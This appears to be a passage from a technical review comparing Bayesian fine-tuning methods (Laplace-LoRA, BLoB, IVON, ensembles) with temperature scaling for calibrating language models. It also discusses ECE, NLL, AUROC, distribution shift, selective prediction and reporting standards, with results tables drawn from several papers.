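$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The method gives each weight a variance of 1/(F + λ), where F is the curvature and λ is the strength of a prior that favours small weights. If λ is 1, a weight with a curvature of 99 gets a standard deviation of 0.1, while a weight that the training data do not constrain keeps a standard deviation of 1. The method then approximates each logit as a linear function of the weights, which turns the distribution over weights into one over logits. It samples logits from this distribution and averages the resulting probabilities.

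**BLoB** learns the uncertainty during training. It gives every entry of the LoRA matrix A a mean and a standard deviation, and treats B as an ordinary matrix. At each step it draws random noise ε and uses the weights

$$W = W_0 + B\,(A_\mu + A_\sigma \cdot \varepsilon)$$

The loss includes a penalty, the KL divergence between the learned distribution and a fixed prior. The penalty grows if the means become large or the standard deviations shrink toward zero, so increasing the logits indefinitely no longer keeps lowering the loss.

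**IVON** is an optimizer that replaces AdamW. It has almost the same implementation but minimizes a variational objective, which scores a whole distribution q over weights instead of one set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}[\ell(\theta)] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, p is the prior and λ now stands for the effective size of the dataset, so the penalty matters more when data are scarce. AdamW scales its steps by recent squared gradients, while IVON uses an estimate h of the curvature, which also gives each weight a variance of 1/(λ(h + δ)), where δ is the weight decay. After training, Cong and colleagues also set the 10% of LoRA weights with the highest variance to zero, reasoning that the model depends on them least.

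**Deep ensembles** use no explicit distribution. They train several adapters with different random seeds and average their probabilities. Samplawski and colleagues use ten adapters.

### Scores on college questions

Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on OpenBookQA with each of the first three methods. For BLoB and IVON, "mean only" means a single prediction from the mean weights, and their other rows average ten samples. The MMLU columns are averages over five college subjects.

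| Method | MMLU accuracy | OpenBookQA ECE | ARC-Challenge ECE | MMLU ECE | MMLU NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 42.1% | 16.3 | 26.6 | 34.2 | 2.16 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 42.1% | 4.6 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 1.37 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 42.1% | 17.1 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 1.30 |
| BLoB, mean only | 41.2% | 7.3 | 14.9 | 16.2 | 1.33 |
| BLoB | 39.6% | 3.8 | 9.3 | 12.0 | 1.29 |
| IVON, mean only | 42.4% | 9.8 | 18.1 | 13.1 | 1.29 |
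| IVON | 41.8% | 7.6 | 14.9 | 12.0 | 1.27 |

Every method cuts the ECE on MMLU by at least half, and most cut it by about two thirds. The NLL falls from far above 1.386, the value for a uniform guess, to just below it.

That is a modest achievement. A model that gave every answer in a subject a confidence equal to its accuracy in that subject would have an average NLL of about 1.31. All the remedies score within about 0.07 of this. They prevent large gaps between the model's confidence and its accuracy, but the probabilities do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

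The table does not show which remedy is best on MMLU. The noise floor on a test of about 100 questions can be about 12 points, and averaging over five subjects does not lower it. The scores of 11.9, 12.0 and 12.0 could therefore come from models with almost no calibration error or several points of error.

The diagonal Laplace method has the lowest ECE on MMLU, but its ECE on OpenBookQA is as high as AdamW's. It was heavily underconfident on ARC-Easy in the case described earlier, and it probably is here too. A model that has low confidence on every question will look well calibrated once the questions are hard enough that its accuracy is also low.

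### Whether training or averaging does the work

The models in the "mean only" rows make one prediction from one set of weights, so any improvement over AdamW comes from the changed training (and, for IVON, the pruning) rather than from averaging predictions. On OpenBookQA, the mean alone accounts for roughly three quarters of the drop in ECE for both BLoB and IVON. On MMLU, it accounts for 81% and 95% respectively, though the noise floor may hide some of the benefit of averaging there.

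This fits the explanation that AdamW training pushes the logits too high, because a method that limits this increase helps even without averaging. The evidence is more mixed in an earlier paper, *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, in which Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six datasets without the pruning step and tested it on familiar data. The average ECE fell from 21.8 points with AdamW to 17.2 with IVON's mean and 10.6 with ten samples, so averaging accounted for more than half of the reduction. Pruning may explain part of the difference between the two papers. In the later one, removing a small share of the most uncertain weights clearly improved the log-likelihood, and removing random weights worked less well.

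Ensembles average the predictions of several models without changing how each is trained, and they improve calibration only a little on shifted data. For Qwen3-8B, the ECEs that Samplawski and colleagues report on five MMLU college subjects average 19.2 points for the ensemble and 21.8 for a single model. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter and averages ten predictions, gives 21.9. The ensemble members start from the same pretrained model and train on the same questions, and AdamW makes each of them overconfident, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

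Laplace-LoRA also keeps AdamW's weights, but it removes most of the overconfidence because its distribution over the weights can be much broader than the spread between separately trained adapters. So averaging predictions can reduce overconfidence on its own if the distribution is broad enough to make the predictions disagree.

### Temperature scaling against Bayesian methods

Cong and colleagues compare the Bayesian methods with AdamW but not with AdamW plus temperature scaling. Samplawski and colleagues make that comparison. They fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3 on OpenBookQA and tested them on the same five college subjects, using MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU with many of its errors corrected. The table gives the average ECE over the five subjects. ScalaBL is an earlier method from the same group that resembles BLoB but learns far fewer variances.

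| Model | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.6 | 14.2 | 26.0 | 22.2 | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.7 | 13.9 | 23.3 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.7 | 11.6 | 23.2 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 11.4 | 14.9 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8 | 10.9 | 12.8 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 12.8 |

Temperature scaling matches or beats the Bayesian methods at almost every model size. For Qwen3-8B, its ECE ranges from 8.2 points in biology to 16.9 in physics, compared with 5.0 to 22.3 for BLoB and 9.8 to 13.6 for Laplace. Differences of two or three points in this table mean little given the noise floor.

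NLL, which has no such noise floor, gives a clearer result. Temperature scaling and BLoB have similar NLL for the two smallest models, about 1.25 for one model and 1.15 for the other. For Qwen3-14B, the average is 0.65 with temperature scaling, 0.70 with both Laplace and ScalaBL, and 0.89 with BLoB.

The temperature also seems to carry over to the college questions. It cuts the ECE of Qwen3-8B by 41% on OpenBookQA and by 42% on MMLU. We would expect this if repeated passes over a small dataset inflate the logits on all questions, familiar or not, because a single temperature can then correct much of the miscalibration on both datasets. It cannot correct the miscalibration that the shift itself adds, which may explain part of why the ECE is 12.6 points on MMLU and 3.3 on OpenBookQA.

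### The case for Bayesian training under large shifts

Lin and colleagues argue in their Bayesian-LoRA paper that a correction fitted after training is a fixed rescaling that stops fitting the data under severe shift, while training with uncertainty builds that uncertainty into the weights. Their method controls each LoRA matrix through a random 9-by-9 matrix. A learned transformation called a normalizing flow gives the entries of this smaller matrix a more flexible distribution than a normal one.

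Yang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, seem to support the claim. The first row is their selected checkpoint. It is the right comparison for temperature scaling here because the checkpoint and the temperature-scaled model have identical accuracies on every shifted test.

| Method | ARC-Challenge ECE | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health | Mean NLL on the four MMLU groups |
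|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, selected checkpoint | 12.2 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 28.4 | 23.2 | 1.53 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.4 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 | 1.41 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 5.5 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 | 1.39 |
| BLoB | 9.6 | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 16.4 | 1.79 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 8.1 | 11.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 1.28 |

Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest ECE in three of the four MMLU groups and the lowest NLL. BLoB also learns its uncertainty during training, but on average it does worse than temperature scaling on both measures. This suggests that learning uncertainty during training does not by itself explain Bayesian-LoRA's better results.

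The gap between Bayesian-LoRA and temperature scaling is also uncertain, because it averages 3 points of ECE while the temperature-scaled scores have a standard deviation of 4.6 to 6.0 points between runs. Unlike the copied baselines, Bayesian-LoRA used label smoothing, and it placed its adapters in different positions. Its advantage may be real, but these differences could explain it instead of Bayesian training.

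Llama-2-7B is still clearly overconfident after each of the remedies. On the health group, which has at least 700 questions, its calibration error is 13 to 18 points. A calibrated model would score about 4 points on that many questions because of sampling noise, so noise alone does not account for the remaining error.

Results on mathematics problems, which the model solves by writing out its reasoning, support Bayesian methods more strongly. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, Lin and colleagues report that temperature scaling lowers the ECE only from 12.2 to 10.7 points and the NLL from 2.17 to 1.96. Laplace, which they also apply after training, lowers the ECE to 7.1 points and the NLL to 0.81. However, the test data were not shifted, and the metrics were computed on the probabilities of whole solutions instead of four answer letters.

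### When the temperature is no help

In at least one experiment, a fitted temperature no longer calibrated the model once the data shifted. Samplawski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on logic circuits written as formulas and tested it on the same kind of circuit drawn as diagrams.

| Method | ECE on formulas | ECE on diagrams | NLL on diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5 | 26.6 | 0.77 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.4 | 29.3 | 0.85 |
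| Laplace | 5.4 | 23.8 | 0.70 |
| BLoB | 2.3 | 21.4 | 0.68 |
| ScalaBL | 3.5 | 22.2 | 0.67 |
| TFB | 8.6 | 6.4 | 0.65 |

With 10,000 training examples and only two passes over them, the model was already well calibrated on formulas, so temperature scaling had almost nothing to correct. The fitted temperature was probably slightly below 1, which made the model more confident on the diagrams, where it was already far too confident. The temperature-scaled model did worse than a uniform guess between two options, which has an NLL of 0.69.

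Its accuracy on diagrams was 61.3% in every run with ordinary training and with several of the other methods. That suggests these models gave the same answer to every diagram and had learned nothing that helped with diagrams.

Most of the Bayesian methods helped only a little. The exception is TFB (Training-Free Bayesianization), which adds noise to a trained adapter and searches for the largest amount of noise that barely changes the loss on the training data. Its ECE on diagrams is 6.4 points, but on the familiar formulas it is less accurate and worse calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning. It seems to have lowered confidence everywhere, much as the diagonal Laplace method did.

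After fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the model is overconfident even on familiar questions, and a temperature fitted on those questions also helps on college exams. In the circuit experiment, the overconfidence comes entirely from the shift and does not show up on familiar data. No method in the table fixes it without making something else worse.

The results on noisy medical images are closer to those on OpenBookQA. At the highest noise level, models using BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB or Laplace assigned much lower confidence to their wrong answers than models with ordinary fine-tuning did, and temperature scaling was competitive with these methods.

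### Small datasets and choosing what to label

Samplawski and colleagues recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier and can collect a validation set. They find Bayesian methods most useful when the base model contains little information about the subject and training data are scarce.

Their own scores suggest that the benefit in those cases is as much in accuracy as in calibration. On MathVerse, where ordinary fine-tuning barely raised accuracy, temperature scaling has a lower ECE (9.7 points) than BLoB (17.1) or ScalaBL (15.3). But the two Bayesian models answer 57% and 58% of the problems correctly, compared with 51% for the temperature-scaled model.

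When Qwen3-8B is trained on only 160 WinoGrande examples, ordinary fine-tuning gives an ECE of 26.4 points, temperature scaling 13.2 and BLoB 12.6. BLoB is again about 2 points more accurate. The comparison favours temperature scaling, which uses a validation set of 30,164 labelled sentences. Someone with that many would train on most of them. A single temperature can be fitted with far fewer, perhaps a few hundred, but even that is more than the 160 training examples. With 10,234 training examples, all the methods perform about equally well.

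Bayesian methods also provide something that a rescaled point estimate cannot, which is a measure of disagreement between plausible models. In active learning, a model helps to choose which examples people should label next. The researchers score each unlabelled example by

$$H\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_n p_n\Bigr] - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_n H[p_n]$$

where H is entropy and p_n is the prediction from the n-th set of weights. Suppose two sets of weights give the first of two options 90% and 10%. The average is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69, but each prediction alone has an entropy of only 0.33, so the score is 0.37. If both sets gave 50%, the average would be the same and the score would be zero. A label is more useful in the first case, because it would show which set of weights is wrong.

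The experiment started with ten labelled graphs from SymbolicRegressionQA and added ten more in each round. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace reached a better NLL than the others, and ScalaBL did especially well. The point-estimate methods chose their examples by entropy, so the result reflects both better choices of examples and better behaviour on tiny training sets. This is still the study's clearest advantage for Bayesian methods.

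### Early stopping and label smoothing

Early stopping ends training, or picks an earlier checkpoint, before the logits grow too large. For Llama-2-7B, checkpoint selection lowered average ECE on MMLU by 12 points, and temperature scaling lowered it by about 5 more. Lin and colleagues choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation NLL, which detects overconfidence more directly than accuracy does.

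Label smoothing with a factor of 0.1 spread over four options changes the target probability to 92.5% for the correct option and 2.5% for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a margin of ln 37, or about 3.6, and raising confidence beyond that point no longer reduces it. But 92.5% is still far too high for questions that the model gets right 42% of the time, and the new target does not lower confidence on those questions specifically.

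Lin and colleagues trained a control version of their method with almost no randomness. Its ECE on OpenBookQA was 9.8 points, compared with 5.7 for the full method, which gives a rough idea of how much the randomness helps. If the control also used label smoothing, smoothing does not explain the difference. They report no MMLU scores for the control.

### Costs

Temperature scaling fits one extra parameter and divides each logit by it. Lin and colleagues found on WinoGrande that most Bayesian methods add little overhead in training but much more at prediction time. The table's values are relative to ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which is 1 in every column.

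| Method | Training time | Peak memory | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace on all LoRA weights | 1.12 | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| Laplace on the last layer only | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.9 |
| BLoB, four samples | 1.11 | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 1.23 | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| Ensemble of three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

IVON adds 1.5 milliseconds to each training step, which otherwise takes 167. Predicting with its mean weights takes the same compute as ordinary LoRA and gives most of the improvement on MMLU, so this is the least compute-intensive of the Bayesian options. Averaging ten samples takes ten passes through the model. IVON has two settings that AdamW lacks, the effective dataset size and the initial variance, and Cong and colleagues (2024) warn that results depend on setting them well.

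Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace, despite its modest memory figure, needs far more memory than any other method when making predictions, and that the need grows quickly with model size. This is probably because the linear approximation requires the sensitivity of every logit to every LoRA weight. With 6 million weights, that is 24 million numbers per question for four answer letters, and 192 billion for the 32,000-token vocabulary that free-form text would require.

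Temperature scaling needs held-out questions with correct answers, which could otherwise be used for training, and such tables do not show this drawback. Setting aside a fifth of the small WinoGrande set would leave 512 sentences for training and 128 for fitting the temperature. BLoB and IVON can train on all 640, although tuning their settings also requires held-out data.

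## What good calibration scores do not show

Temperature scaling and Bayesian fine-tuning can greatly lower a model's ECE, but a low ECE shows only that confidence matched accuracy, on average, among answers with similar confidence on one particular test. The model may still be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, badly calibrated for some of its users, or overconfident on a different set of questions. A low NLL rules out some of these faults but not all.

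### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores are useless for finding mistakes because they are all the same. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this example to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall.

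The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the chance of winning a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half a win. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence carries no information and 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

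The ten questions from the section on ECE have six right and four wrong answers, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in eight pairs, the same confidence in nine and lower confidence in seven. AUROC is therefore (8 + 4.5)/24, or 0.52. The table compares this model with two others that also get six of ten answers right:

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on the five most confident answers |
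|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 60% | 0 points | 0.50 | 60% on average |
| Five at 95%, three at 75%, two at 55% | 21 points | 0.52 | 60% |
| Five at 99%, all right; five at 90%, one right | 35.5 points | 0.92 | 100% |

The third model has by far the worst ECE, but it is the only one whose confidence helps someone who has time to check only half the answers. Its miscalibration is also easy to fix. Changing 99% to 100% and 90% to 20% would bring its ECE to zero and leave its AUROC at 0.92. No such rule can raise the AUROC of the constant forecast.

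AUROC has the opposite limitation because it depends only on the order of the confidences. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of two models that are both right 65% of the time, where one reports 65% confidence in every answer and the other reports 99%. Their AUROCs are identical, although the second model is overconfident by 34 percentage points.

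Nearly constant forecasts also occur in real models. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to state their confidence in their solutions to maths problems. With one training method, a 30-billion-parameter model reached an ECE of 2.3 points but an AUROC of only 0.508. With another, its ECE was almost the same, at 2.2 points, but its AUROC was 0.797. The Brier score, computed on whether each answer was right, distinguishes the two methods. It was 0.143 for the first, about what a constant forecast would get at that accuracy, and 0.115 for the second.

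Some measures penalize constant forecasts by design. MacroCE averages the calibration error separately over right and wrong answers, then weights the two averages equally, so any constant forecast scores 50 points. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) found that the usual calibration methods did not significantly improve MacroCE in question answering. NLL also reveals a constant forecast, but only when compared with the benchmark for the model's accuracy, as with the college exam scores in the previous section.

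### Abstaining on the least confident answers

In selective prediction, a system accepts the model's most confident answers and passes the rest to a person. The share it accepts is called coverage. If the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, accuracy on the accepted answers rises as coverage falls. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) reports that rejecting less than 30% of the answers from the open model Gemma-7B raised accuracy on the rest by about 15 points.

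Shihab and colleagues used selective prediction to test their own Bayesian method. The method restricts the adapter matrices to perpendicular columns of length one (the set of such matrices is called a Stiefel manifold) and learns how uncertain their directions are. At 80% coverage, accuracy was 91.2% with this method, 87.8% with ordinary LoRA and 89.5% with an ensemble of five LoRA models. With any of the three, a reviewer would get 200 of every 1,000 questions. The 800 accepted answers would include about 70 errors with the Bayesian method, 98 with ordinary LoRA and 84 with the ensemble.

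These accuracies are for models fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on SNLI, a mild shift, so they do not show how the method would do on exam questions in a new subject. On the same test, the ECE and AUROC for Llama-2-7B were:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 points | 0.712 |
| Laplace | 7.2 points | 0.768 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.4 points | not reported |
| Ensemble of five | 5.8 points | 0.801 |
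| Stiefel prior | 4.9 points | 0.821 |

Shihab and colleagues report no AUROC for temperature scaling because, they argue, it provides no uncertainty for individual answers. This is mistaken, since a temperature-scaled model still gives each answer its own confidence. When questions have two options, dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same, though it can change slightly with MNLI's three options. Temperature scaling would therefore probably have scored about 0.71. It beats Laplace on ECE here but is probably worse at choosing which answers to check.

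A well-calibrated model can also lose many correct answers when it abstains to reduce errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. In the published results they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

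### Errors that cancel between groups

Opposite errors can cancel between groups of users, as they did between the two types of question in the section on shift. If a model gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 90% right in English but 70% in Spanish, its ECE over equal numbers of both is zero, even though it is overconfident for Spanish speakers.

Computing the ECE for each group and then averaging keeps errors in different groups from cancelling, and the earlier tables' averages for college subjects were computed this way. But in small groups, sampling noise inflates the ECE. The signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, is more practical because it has no upward bias. Its standard error for 100 answers is about 4 or 5 points, so among twenty groups of that size, about one will show a gap of 8 points or more by chance. A gap of zero can also occur when overconfidence and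 underconfidence cancel within a group. Multicalibration, described earlier, formalizes the requirement that a model be calibrated within groups.

Irrelevant details can also affect a model's confidence. *Calibrated?* (2026) added clinically irrelevant mentions of sexual orientation and religion to medical questions. Mentions of homosexuality lowered the AUROC of OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, by 3.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and combining them with mentions of religion lowered it by up to 3.7 points. The same kinds of additions raised GPT-5.1's AUROC. An average over all patients would show neither effect.

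### One shift says little about the next

Low calibration error on some datasets does not show that a model will stay calibrated under distribution shift. The 30-billion-parameter model that Finlay and colleagues trained with their own method had an ECE of 2.2 points on maths problems and 2.5 on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, but 39.9 on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. The temperature-scaled model in the circuit experiment was similarly miscalibrated when diagrams replaced formulas.

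The simplest way to try to detect such a failure from the new questions alone is to use the model's mean confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. The estimate's error is the signed gap, which is zero if the model is calibrated on the new data. On SimpleQA, Finlay and colleagues' smaller model had an accuracy of 5.1% and an ECE of 72.0 points before calibration training. Its mean confidence must have been between 67% and 77%, so the estimate would have been more than 60 points too high.

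A better estimate assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does. When Llama-3.2-3B moved from OpenBookQA to the college subjects, its mean confidence fell by about 22 points to 76%, which would put its accuracy at 60%. Its actual accuracy was 42%, so the estimate was closer than mean confidence but still 18 points too high. The correction removes the overconfidence already present on familiar questions, but not the overconfidence that the shift adds. The threshold method of Garg and colleagues also assumes that confidence keeps some of its old relation to accuracy.

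*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) describes a second model, trained on other datasets, that predicts a language model's accuracy on a new dataset from its confidences. For OPT-13B, an open model answering multiple-choice questions from a few examples in the prompt, the average error was 3.9 points with 200 unlabelled questions and 2.6 with 1,000. Such a predictor can learn that a model is usually overconfident by 30 points, but it fails if the new dataset does not follow the pattern of the old ones.

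*Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators* (2023) reports upper and lower bounds on performance instead of a single estimate. Several trained discriminators predict whether each answer is correct, and their votes set the bounds. The bounds show the uncertainty in the estimate, but the discriminators may make errors on unfamiliar data.

### Confidence in free text

The results for fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models mostly concern the probability of a single answer letter. When a model writes its own answer, researchers use several numbers as measures of its confidence, and a good calibration score for one is weak evidence that the others are well calibrated.

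Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. It falls with length, so a 20-token answer in which each token has a probability of 95% has a sequence probability of 36%. It also depends on wording, because a model can split its probability among several ways of giving the same answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and writes "Canberra" with probability 50%, "It's Canberra" with 30% and "The capital is Canberra" with 15%. These add up to 95% for Canberra, but no single sequence has more than 50%.

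If the task has a fixed list of answers, dividing each answer's probability by the total for the list solves much of this problem. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) do this for classification in *Know When You're Wrong*. For open questions, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and divide the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No". Over seven tasks, the division raised the average AUROC of Gemma-3-4B from 0.54 to 0.75 but hardly changed that of GLM-4-9B.

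Calibration can also differ between kinds of confidence. GLM-4-9B's ECE was between 1.6 and 8.6 points on the four tasks that used label probabilities, and between 13.7 and 31.5 on the three that used self-evaluation. The tasks differed as well, so the kind of confidence may not be the only reason for the gap.

Other researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or sample several answers and use the share that agree as the confidence. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 70%. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares these two signals by AUROC rather than ECE, because stated percentages are often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. Agreement measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets 100% confidence.

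Finlay and colleagues train a model to state its confidence twice, once before it reasons about a problem and once after it answers. They train the first number to match the share of several attempts that succeed, because the model can judge only the question at that point. They train the second to match whether the particular answer is right. They train only on maths problems. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, using the confidence stated after the answer. "Ordinary" training rewards right answers and ignores confidence.

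| Test | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 78.0% | 21.1 points | 2.8 points | 0.806 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 60.9 points | 9.3 points | 0.585 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63.0% | 31.7 points | 8.2 points | 0.809 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 78.9 points | 29.6 points | 0.669 |

The accuracies are for the CALIBER model. On every test, its ECE is much lower than after ordinary training, but it is roughly 3 to 11 times as high on the shifted tests as on maths. The ECEs on GPQA and TriviaQA are about equal, but the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well only on TriviaQA. Its Brier score on GPQA is 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would get by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on that test.

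Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets. On maths, the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE hardly changed (2.4 points). On the shifted tests, it rose to 12.3, 12.8 and 52.9 points, so the choice of what confidence should predict mattered mainly under shift.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between judging an answer and judging a question. A model that samples its answers may solve the same problem in 60 of 100 attempts. A forecast of 60% then matches the success rate for the question exactly, but its average Brier score against single answers is 0.24, because each answer is either right or wrong. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 against the success rate and 0.28 against single answers. In both cases, the difference of 0.24 is the variance in correctness between attempts, which no forecast made before the answer can remove.

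Deciding how many attempts to run requires knowing the success rate. If the rate is 60% and attempts are independent, four attempts give a 97% chance of at least one right answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues tested predictions of Qwen3-8B's success on maths problems within 64 attempts. Predictions based on whether one sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.154. Those from a linear model trained on Qwen's internal activations to predict success rates had an error of 0.013.

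In tests, stated confidence in the question varied widely in quality. It was often the best method tested for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. But for Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, it had a Brier score of 0.467, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers.

### When people disagree about the answer

ECE treats each answer as right or wrong, which suits a physics exam better than a question of interpretation. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this makes ECE misleading when people disagree about the answer. Suppose 60% of people think that one sentence follows from another and 40% think it doesn't. A model that matches these shares has 60% confidence in "follows". The test counts the majority answer as correct, so across many such questions the model's accuracy is 100% and its ECE is 40 points. Its ECE would improve only if its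 confidence moved away from the actual split in people's answers.

One test used ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgements for each pair of sentences. A forecast equal to the actual vote shares had an ECE of 25 points, compared with 14 for RoBERTa fine-tuned on SNLI and 3 for the same model after temperature scaling. Lower ECE is better, so the forecast that exactly matched human opinion scored worst of the three.

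Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the vote shares on each question. Temperature scaling reduced the average distance between the two only from 0.26 to 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1. It made both very bad and almost perfect predictions rarer.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) compute ECE against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers instead of majority labels. In an artificial example, fitting a temperature to majority labels lowered the usual ECE from 3.3 to 1.1 points but raised the ECE against randomly drawn labels from 6.3 to 9.6. The fitted temperature of 0.62 made the model more confident on questions where 30% of annotators disagreed with the majority. They also found that one randomly chosen annotation per example is enough to fit a suitable temperature, so a dataset doesn't need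 to record full vote shares.

This choice makes sense if a user will encounter one person's judgement at a time, while the direct comparison is better for judging individual predictions. Both need more than the majority label. The problem is small for OpenBookQA and college physics, but it affects MNLI and SNLI, the source of the selective prediction results above. It is probably smaller in those two datasets than ChaosNLI suggests, because ChaosNLI consists of pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

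### Decisions and costs

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that even accurate predictions of human opinion need not lead to good decisions. Good decisions also depend on how serious different mistakes are.

Suppose checking an answer costs $1 and always reveals the truth, while acting on a wrong answer costs $10. Acting on an answer with confidence c has an expected cost of $10(1 − c), which is less than the cost of checking only when c is above 90%. Two models each answer 100 four-option questions and get 86 right. Model A gives every answer 92% confidence, and model B gives every answer 70%.

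| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 6 points | 16 points |
| NLL, with the remaining probability split evenly | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Total cost if an error costs $10 | $140 | $100 |
| Total cost if an error costs $5 | $70 | $100 |

When an error costs $10, users act on all of model A's answers and pay for 14 errors. They check all of model B's answers, which is the right decision at 86% accuracy, so model B is cheaper even though its ECE and NLL are worse. When an error costs $5, the threshold for acting falls to 80%, so acting is the right decision and model A is cheaper.

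A calibration error changes a decision only when the stated confidence and the true chance of being right lie on opposite sides of the decision threshold. With a threshold of 90%, model A's error of 6 points changes the decision, even though it is smaller than model B's error of 16 points, which doesn't cross the threshold. A proper score such as NLL in effect averages the loss from decisions over many thresholds, so it is a sensible guide when the losses from different mistakes aren't yet known. When they are known, it is better to compute the expected loss directly.

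How a model's confidences are distributed also matters. Xie and colleagues let Qwen3-4B look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had confidences in between. After supervised fine-tuning on the same kinds of task, the same change in threshold increased the share from 2% to 84%. With lookups on 58% of questions, the fine-tuned model gained 18.8 points of accuracy, compared with 19.8 points with lookups on every question. The original model's confidence was useful for finding errors (its AUROC on these questions was 0.83), but it gave users little control over how many lookups the model made.

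### What to report

A reader can check most of these inferences if a paper gives the following for each method:

- accuracy and the number of test questions
- mean confidence minus accuracy, with its sign
- ECE, with the number and type of bins, an interval, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get
- NLL beside the uniform guess, ln K, and the constant forecast at the model's accuracy
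- AUROC or accuracy at several levels of coverage
- all of these separately for familiar data, each shifted test and any group of users that matters

For free-text answers, the paper also has to define confidence and how it decided whether an answer was correct.

The intervals should reflect the choice of questions as well as differences between training runs. A bootstrap does this by repeatedly drawing questions at random from the test set, with replacement, and recomputing the score. It does not remove the upward bias of ECE, so researchers should also report the score that a perfectly calibrated model would get. When comparing two methods, researchers should use the same draws for both and report an interval for the difference, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does for AUROC.

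*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) comes close to this standard in its study of a system that decides which cases need human review. It reports AUROC with bootstrap intervals, the Brier score, ECE with ten equal-width bins, accuracy at different coverage levels, and the share of wrong decisions that go unreviewed. On 200 cases, the best model's AUROC was 0.85, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.90. A single college subject in MMLU has about half as many questions, so its interval would be wider.
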